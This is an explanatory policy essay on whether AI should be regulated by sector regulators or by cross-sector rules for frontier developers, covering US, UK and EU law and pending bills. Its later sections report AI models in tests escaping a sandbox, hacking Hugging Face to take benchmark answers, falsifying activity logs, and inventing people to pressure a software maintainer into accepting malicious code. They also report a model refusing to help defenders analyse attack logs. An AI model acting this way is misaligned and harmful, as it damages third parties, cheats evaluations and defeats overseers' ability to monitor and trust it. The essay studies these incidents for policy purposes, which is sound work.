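If a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, its maker generally has 30 days to report this to the FDA. The FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious enough. Makers of devices that connect to the internet must also have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale.

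Incident reports work best for failures that somebody notices. But an AI tool might become slightly less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients, and no single doctor would see the pattern. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal powers it lacks for overseeing AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to assess whether it needed new powers to monitor these devices after they are sold. Others think the FDA's existing powers are adequate.

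The FDA authorised only ten AI devices in the decade after 1995, but 253 in 2024 alone. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 76% of them, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These numbers show that a sector regulator can handle many AI products without halting innovation, but not whether the products are good for patients.

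None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA gave RecovryAI's generative AI app for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. Meanwhile, anyone can ask a general chatbot about a lump or chest pain, and the chatbot may not count as a device if its developer does not intend it for medical use. Some people have suggested regulating medical chatbots more like doctors than like devices, or involving other agencies. The FDA's experience is therefore strong evidence for sectoral regulation of AI with one clear purpose, but much weaker evidence for sectoral regulation of general-purpose models.

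### Banks

Banking regulators supervise banks and expect them to control the risks of their own software, usually without approving it before use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator told banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race or sex, and gives rejected applicants a right to know the reasons. These requirements apply whether a clerk or an AI model makes the decision.

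This is more flexible than the FDA's system, because a bank can change a model without waiting for permission. But it relies on the bank understanding its own models, which is harder when it rents one from an AI company. AI agents that act on their own raise a further problem. After a hack of the model-sharing website Hugging Face and similar incidents with rogue agents, Malakian's *AI regulation* (2026) asked who in the financial industry was responsible for removing the "gray areas".

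### Britain's 2023 white paper

The UK government adopted the sectoral approach in March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields and proposed no new AI law or regulator. IOSH's *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023) lists the principles as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. The regulators included the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority.

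The principles had no legal force of their own at first. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) explains that regulators would apply them through guidance, while a central government team monitored the results. Ministers argued that rushing to regulate would stifle innovation. The UK government later defended its "agile, sector-based approach" by saying it let regulators design measures for the risks in each part of the economy.

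More than three years later, Britain still has no general AI law, but ministers have become less confident that existing regulators are enough. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told reporters that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*). In October the AI minister promised stronger safeguards (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). The same article quoted a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security".

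That month, ministers also proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would be a cross-sector power over developers, although ministers put it in a security bill rather than an AI law.

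In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards for frontier AI. For example, officials had no statutory power to examine models, companies had no general duty to report incidents, and nobody had the power to stop a dangerous system.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still rejected a British AI law in December. In a BBC interview reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), he warned that it could cut Britain off from the newest models. His argument differs from that of the 2023 white paper, which presented existing regulators as the best way to handle AI. Reynolds was concerned that a country with few frontier developers has little power over them. Someone who thought sectoral rules inadequate could agree with him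 and ask for an international agreement instead.

### The White House framework

The White House's March 2026 framework takes the sectoral approach for the United States, and under it Congress would create no new federal body to write AI rules. The White House also wants "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI products under relaxed rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the plan. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* argues that a patchwork of state laws is confusing and costly, and that heavy regulation would let China take the lead in AI.

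However, the framework is sectoral only for uses of AI. The White House would forbid states to regulate AI development, arguing that it has "key foreign policy and national security implications". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, but they could not punish a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

The White House would take oversight of AI development away from the states without giving it to a civilian federal regulator. It asks only that national security agencies be able to understand frontier models, consult their developers and plan for any dangers. On paper, the FDA would keep its authority over a hospital's AI scan reader, while intelligence and defence agencies would be the main government bodies studying the underlying model.

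A reasonable argument for this division is that medical regulators know about patients and security agencies know about foreign hackers. But the division does not support the broader claim that AI is an ordinary technology whose risks existing regulators can manage. The White House has turned to security agencies for help because it evidently thinks frontier models raise problems those regulators cannot handle. The framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, so none of this takes legal effect until Congress passes a law.

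### The European Union's mixture

The European Union's AI Act is a cross-sector law, but it gives sector regulators a large role. Under the 2024 version, which the EU amended in 2026, AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check. That version divides these products into two groups.

Manufacturers of medical devices, lifts and toys have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing product law. To avoid two separate inspections, the assessment under the product law also covers the Act's requirements. Cars, trains and aircraft are still governed by their own sector's laws. The Act's requirements do not apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for these products.

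The 2024 Act also covers some high-risk uses outside product safety law, such as deciding who gets a loan. Banks must follow its requirements, which their existing supervisors normally enforce. Sector regulators can therefore enforce a cross-sector law. A strict supporter of the sectoral approach would go further and treat medical devices like cars, letting the medical regulator decide what evidence to require for AI in a scanner.

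## The case for cross-sector rules under a civilian regulator

Supporters of cross-sector rules think that some dangers come from an AI model itself rather than from a particular use of it. If a model can plan a cyberattack or deceive its developer, the danger exists before any bank or hospital has bought a product. At that stage only the developer can test the model, retrain it or secure its weights, so supporters want the law to place duties on developers.

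They also want a civilian body to enforce those duties in public. Secrecy makes sense when an intelligence agency is tracking foreign hackers, but it means outsiders can't judge whether officials treated a company too harshly or too leniently. A civilian regulator normally publishes its rules, explains its decisions and has to defend them in court. It can still ask intelligence agencies for advice.

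### The 2023 argument

The best-known early statement of this position is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published about seven months after ChatGPT appeared. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models create three problems for regulators. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and developers may notice them only after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once people are using a model. The abilities can also spread quickly, because companies publish model weights, thieves steal them and competitors copy the methods.

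The group wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report to regulators, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing frontier models. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine their models, base release decisions on the results, and keep monitoring the models after release.

Later events support some of this. In June 2026, researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, the sort of failure the group had in mind. American states have since passed laws on safety plans and reporting but have not adopted licensing.

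### What such a law requires

Legislators usually decide which companies to cover by combining a compute threshold with a minimum revenue, so that universities and small firms are exempt from most of the duties. A covered company has to publish a safety framework describing which AI abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Some laws also require the company to hire an auditor to check that it followed its framework. The company must report serious incidents to officials, who can seek fines if it breaks the rules.

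If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that gives a novice useful help in making a pathogen, and then releases one anyway, the state can act without waiting for an outbreak or proving that the model caused it. These laws are less effective against companies that promise too little, because developers write their own frameworks and can easily comply with vague ones.

Ramzanali and Lenhart point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the states have moved faster than the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main differences between these laws.

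| State law | Takes effect | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |

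California will also soon start to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires nearly every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers and reduce them, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

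The wording of these laws determines which incidents they cover. California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently without injuring anyone, so that clause would not cover the breach.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. But OpenAI also told the public, so European law may have had little to do with its decision to report.

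### The FRONTIER Act

In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a national law, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. It uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill sorts companies above that threshold into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

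Every company that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the Under Secretary about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report on them at least every six months.

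An auditor would check whether a company follows its framework, and a verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier's judgment and the minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary would partly answer the objection that companies write their own promises. Loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt.

The test verifiers would apply is less convincing. Under the bill, a company has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate either. A verifier who expected a model to transform cancer research might approve it despite an appreciable chance of disaster, while another might reject it on the same evidence.

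The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to explain each order, state what would end it and justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. The company could then go to court. Fines could reach $1 million a day for most violations, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

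These limits would answer much of the criticism of the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. According to the sponsors' summary, no federal official could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. An administration could perhaps still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign military use.

The bill has other gaps. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the company could avoid regulation until Congress amended the law. Injured people could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, although a verifier that approved unsafe models could lose its licence. The Under Secretary would depend on the secretary of commerce for the job, so the regulator would be civilian but not independent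 of the president.

The most disputed clause would stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the ban would last three years and had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The summary gives no time limit.

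### Commerce or Homeland Security

Trahan argued for a civilian regulator at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. According to Roll Call, she said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

The bill would still keep some information from the public. People would see the companies' frameworks and edited versions of the audits and assessments, with reasons for what the companies had cut. Incident reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only an anonymised yearly summary of them. Material that verifiers gave the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Even so, people would learn much more than they can from the White House's voluntary testing framework, which was still unpublished when Trahan spoke.

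The main rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to a security department. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of compute, offered by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

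Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could respond to an incident by ordering a company to slow or stop a system, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Incidents would include unintended behaviour by an AI system that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider and then go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

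*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the recent OpenAI breach and the Commerce Department's recent, awkward use of export law against Anthropic. However, the bill might not cover the OpenAI breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the models reached a real company's computers, but legislators would do better to settle the question in the bill itself.

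The power to shut systems down is useful in a crisis, and Homeland Security is a reasonable place for it because the department already protects critical infrastructure. But that power doesn't replace routine oversight. The Kill Switch Act requires no published safety framework or yearly audit, and Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after something had gone wrong. Congress could pass both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, but the FRONTIER Act reserves emergency orders for the Commerce Department, so Congress would have to reconcile that clause with Homeland Security's power.

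A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) note that Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill would leave the decision to private actors. They warn that calling the problem "cybersecurity" can substitute for thinking about hard policy choices.

Neither House bill has got far. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two committees in July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to take it up that month and to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Roll Call reported in mid-September that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support. The House speaker, Mike Johnson,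 said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants stricter rules than either bill contains. In June 2026 he argued that Executive Order 14409, which relies on voluntary testing, should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research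 and development.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people time to examine each model before it influenced its successor.

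David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. People who make this charge about AI usually suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The size of that advantage depends on the thresholds. Suppose complying with the FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties cost $10 million a year. A company just large enough to be covered, spending $1 billion on AI over three years, would spend about 3% of its AI budget on compliance. A company spending $10 billion a year would spend 0.1%. The 3% cost would probably not drive the smaller company out, and a startup below the threshold would be exempt from these duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen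 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Scott Franklin, another sponsor, as saying the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies.

Amodei's waiting period is hard to explain as self-interest. It would bind whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give that company's competitors time to catch up, so Anthropic would benefit mainly when it was behind.

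The power to block models could favour Anthropic. Because developers cannot recall published weights, a cautious regulator might block models with public weights more often than those of Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. That could still be the right decision on safety grounds, so it would be difficult to tell regulatory capture from good regulation.

All the large developers would gain from a ban on state rules, because they would have one set of duties to meet instead of several. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in September that OpenAI was lobbying Congress, publicly and privately, for a national safety framework. This lobbying is consistent with both the capture theory and a sincere wish for national rules.

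Proving capture would take better evidence than this. Drafts might show that a company wrote its own exemption, or lobbying records might show that it tried to weaken its own duties while defending those that burdened its competitors. After a law passed, researchers could check whether new companies stopped entering the market, whether waivers went mostly to established firms, and whether officials left to work for the companies they had supervised.

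The public evidence so far is mostly about motives, and it is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, even though his company, Meta, is one of the giants that regulation supposedly protects. He might have expected Meta's rivals to have more influence over the regulator, but either way the industry does not have a single interest.

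Leaving matters to the White House does not prevent capture either. In June, officials settled the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in private negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. A well-connected company could benefit from such negotiations, and there might be no public record of them.

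### An industry-funded body or a new agency

The charge of regulatory capture is more serious when the industry pays for its own regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded regulator for AI in July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American stockbrokers it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

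The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes Hassabis's proposal for a new body that would test AI models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

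The three experts who wrote the council's article, including a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, thought the idea could work. But they compared companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. They recommended that no industry money go towards writing the standards, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. They also warned that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. That risk counts against any central tester, including a civilian one, and is a good reason for a civilian regulator to get help from security agencies.

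Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and answers to the SEC. AI has no equivalent of either. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight.

The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. Under that plan the center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline, so the requirement would depend on the center having enough staff to finish on time. The institute still thought the government might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors,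 since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. That is also an argument against the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by using laws written for other industries, much as hasty fixes in software cause problems later. One of their examples is the June order against Anthropic, which relied on an export law. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but those companies also depend on cloud computing, search engines and personal data, which Congress has never properly regulated. The new agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data from surveillance and theft.

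An agency with a remit this broad might be harder to capture, because it would deal with many companies whose interests conflict. It would also be much harder to create. The White House opposes any new federal body to write AI rules, and Congress has not passed even the narrower FRONTIER Act. Any new agency would have to compete for staff with the companies it regulated, which already employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. An office inside the Commerce Department could probably start work sooner, and Congress could move it into a larger agency later.

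## Whether rules on uses can catch the worst harms in time

Sector-specific rules can prevent the worst harms from AI only if two conditions hold. The harm must arise in a use that some agency has the authority to regulate, and regulators must be able to learn from early failures before an irreversible one happens. Aviation meets both conditions. Regulators have authority over aircraft, and even after a terrible crash, investigators can find the cause and regulators can change the rules.

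### One model, four cases

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model. While the company is still testing it, the model breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers. Later, a bank uses the model to screen loan applicants, a hospital uses it to read scans, and a criminal gang uses it to attack an electricity company.

| Case | Who can act | Legal hook | Earliest moment to act |
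|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decision | The bank's supervisor | Lending law and rules on checking models | During routine supervision |
| Diagnosis | The FDA | Medical device law, if the maker intends the software for diagnosis | Usually before sale |
| Cyberattack | The energy regulator and the police | Security standards for the electricity company, and criminal law | Before the attack for the electricity company's defences, afterwards for the gang |
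| Misconduct in testing | No sector regulator | Possibly a cross-sector law on reporting incidents | After the developer reports it |

The bank's supervisor has the easiest job, because lending law already covers decisions made by a model, and the bank can correct a mistake by reconsidering the loan and paying compensation.

If an AI tool that reads scans misses a tumour, the harm to that patient may be irreversible, but the FDA can still get the tool withdrawn before it misses thousands more. The FDA's authority may not cover a general chatbot that a patient shows a scan to.

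In the cyberattack, neither the energy regulator nor the police can make the developer change the model. The commentator Alex Goryachev points out that a planned federal rule on reporting cyberattacks has a similar limit, since it covers operators of critical infrastructure but not AI laboratories.

The sectoral approach helps least when a model misbehaves in testing, before any regulated business has started to use it. Criminal law is a poor substitute because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in.

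### Hacking ability before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos 5 model that the US government restricted two months later. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence and distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing code that exploits it. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and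 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, got only one minor discovery and four false alarms from the model.

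Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The tests' main limit, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, was that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

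This evidence supports Anthropic's caution but doesn't show that a disaster was close. It also shows a gap in sectoral regulation. The regulators of banks and power companies would have had to deal with any attacks, but Anthropic discovered the ability and decided who could use it.

### Misconduct during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so it could measure the most the models could do. It had also cut them off from the internet, except for a tool for installing software packages.

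According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in this tool and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They inferred that the model-sharing website Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Apparently without being told to, they then broke into its systems, partly with stolen login details, and took the answers from its database.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, there were roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Some agents falsified the records of their activity. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so rules covering only products on sale would not have applied to it.

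AISI had an incident of its own later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

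Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it does not show how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a setup mistake made the exercise appear impossible to complete legitimately, though agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

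In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test, so they may have become better behaved or merely better at recognising tests.

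Anthropic has found four incidents in hacking tests of its own models. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of misconduct, because Claude had good reason to treat its targets as imaginary, but they still suggest that the people running the tests were careless.

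None of this fell to a sector regulator, and the cross-sector laws in the United States were poorly suited to it too. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the California, New York and Illinois laws, which share one definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company might have to investigate for weeks before it knew whether that was true, even though reports are meant to tell officials that something needs investigating.

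The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem. Its definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects. The European Commission interprets the duty to report as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but this interpretation does not bind the courts. It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

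Legislators have had to ask for information instead. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in September, about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. Mehta (2026) concluded in *Out of Bounds* that the breach exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' security and in how governments oversee AI.

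### Help with biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring but also more out of date. AI models began to beat specialists on written biology tests in early 2025. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a researcher noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory, where success also depends on practical skill.

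*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

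These percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even a doubling of the success rate, to about ten people, might not have been statistically significant. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures of success.

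AI helped much more with tasks that could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk.

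A reasonable reading is that AI in 2025 made it much easier to know what to do, but not much easier to do it. That may have changed, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist who wanted to cause harm would already have the practical skill the novices lacked, and neither study measured how much AI would help such a person.

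The biological evidence therefore doesn't show that AI has made beginners able to cause mass death. But if AI did make this possible in future, no sector regulator would be well placed to notice. Authorities can inspect laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but they would not normally know about somebody at home asking a chatbot for advice.

### Defending the places where damage lands

Supporters of sector-specific rules can answer much of this by pointing to resilience, the approach that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to restrictions on models. Regulators don't need to know anything about the model to make hospitals repair faulty software, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, or check that banks can resist fraud.

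Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) applied this reasoning to the summer's incidents and blamed human failures, since OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, supplied the tools and failed to contain behaviour that its own test had prompted. It argued that AI mostly speeds up old cyber threats, and called on US officials to take defence seriously. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) warned that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

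The incidents partly support this view. An alert maintainer stopped the worst attack in AISI's exercise, and AISI recommended ordinary security measures as the most effective response. Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. According to Alex Goryachev, Hugging Face asked a leading American model to help read more than 17,000 logs of the attack, but the model refused because its safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an intruder. Hugging Face had to rely on open models instead.

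Blaming human failure, however, is a weak argument against regulating developers. Aviation regulators deal with human mistakes, such as a mechanic forgetting to tighten a bolt, but no sector regulator inspects the laboratory where OpenAI's mistakes happened.

Patching repairs known flaws, so it cannot help with a flaw that nobody has found, and OpenAI's models exploited several of those. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. A big bank can probably do that, but a rural hospital with one technician may not be able to, and the volunteer who maintains a piece of free software may not belong to any regulated sector.

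Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, including one with public weights, and it also catches people who never used AI. But customers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the rule has to cover nearly all suppliers in nearly all countries. Screening controls a step that many attackers would have to go through, rather than protecting the place where the harm occurs, since a pandemic spreads everywhere. Supporters of cross-sector rules can make the same argument for regulating the few companies that train frontier models.

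The case for defending the target is strongest for banks, which have money, experienced security staff and supervisors who can order improvements. But making banks harder to rob may lead criminals to go after their customers or less protected businesses.

Better defences would be worth having even if every government also regulated AI developers. But when the problem is a leaky test environment, they are an expensive substitute for regulation, because OpenAI could fix that environment for far less than it would cost to protect every organisation its models might attack. The case for relying on defence is stronger once similar models have public weights, because by then there is no single company to regulate.

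### Why the threat of lawsuits is too weak

Lawsuits could fill some of the gaps between sectors. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, even if no regulator oversees it. But this reason becomes too weak when the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $100 billion. But the firm can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion.

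Suppose a safety programme costing $30 billion would remove the danger completely. It would spare society an average loss of $100 billion, for a net gain of $70 billion. But the firm would avoid an average loss of only $10 billion, so paying for the programme would leave it $20 billion worse off. A firm that cared only about its shareholders' money would therefore release the model without the programme, even if the courts worked perfectly.

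If the possible damage were $500 billion, the firm could pay for all of it. Its average loss would then be $5 billion, the same as society's, and it would buy any protection that cost less than that. Liability is therefore a good deterrent until the damage exceeds roughly the value of the firm, after which extra damage costs the firm nothing. The problem is worse for small companies. A firm worth $10 billion would face an average loss of only $100 million from the model that could do $10 trillion of damage.

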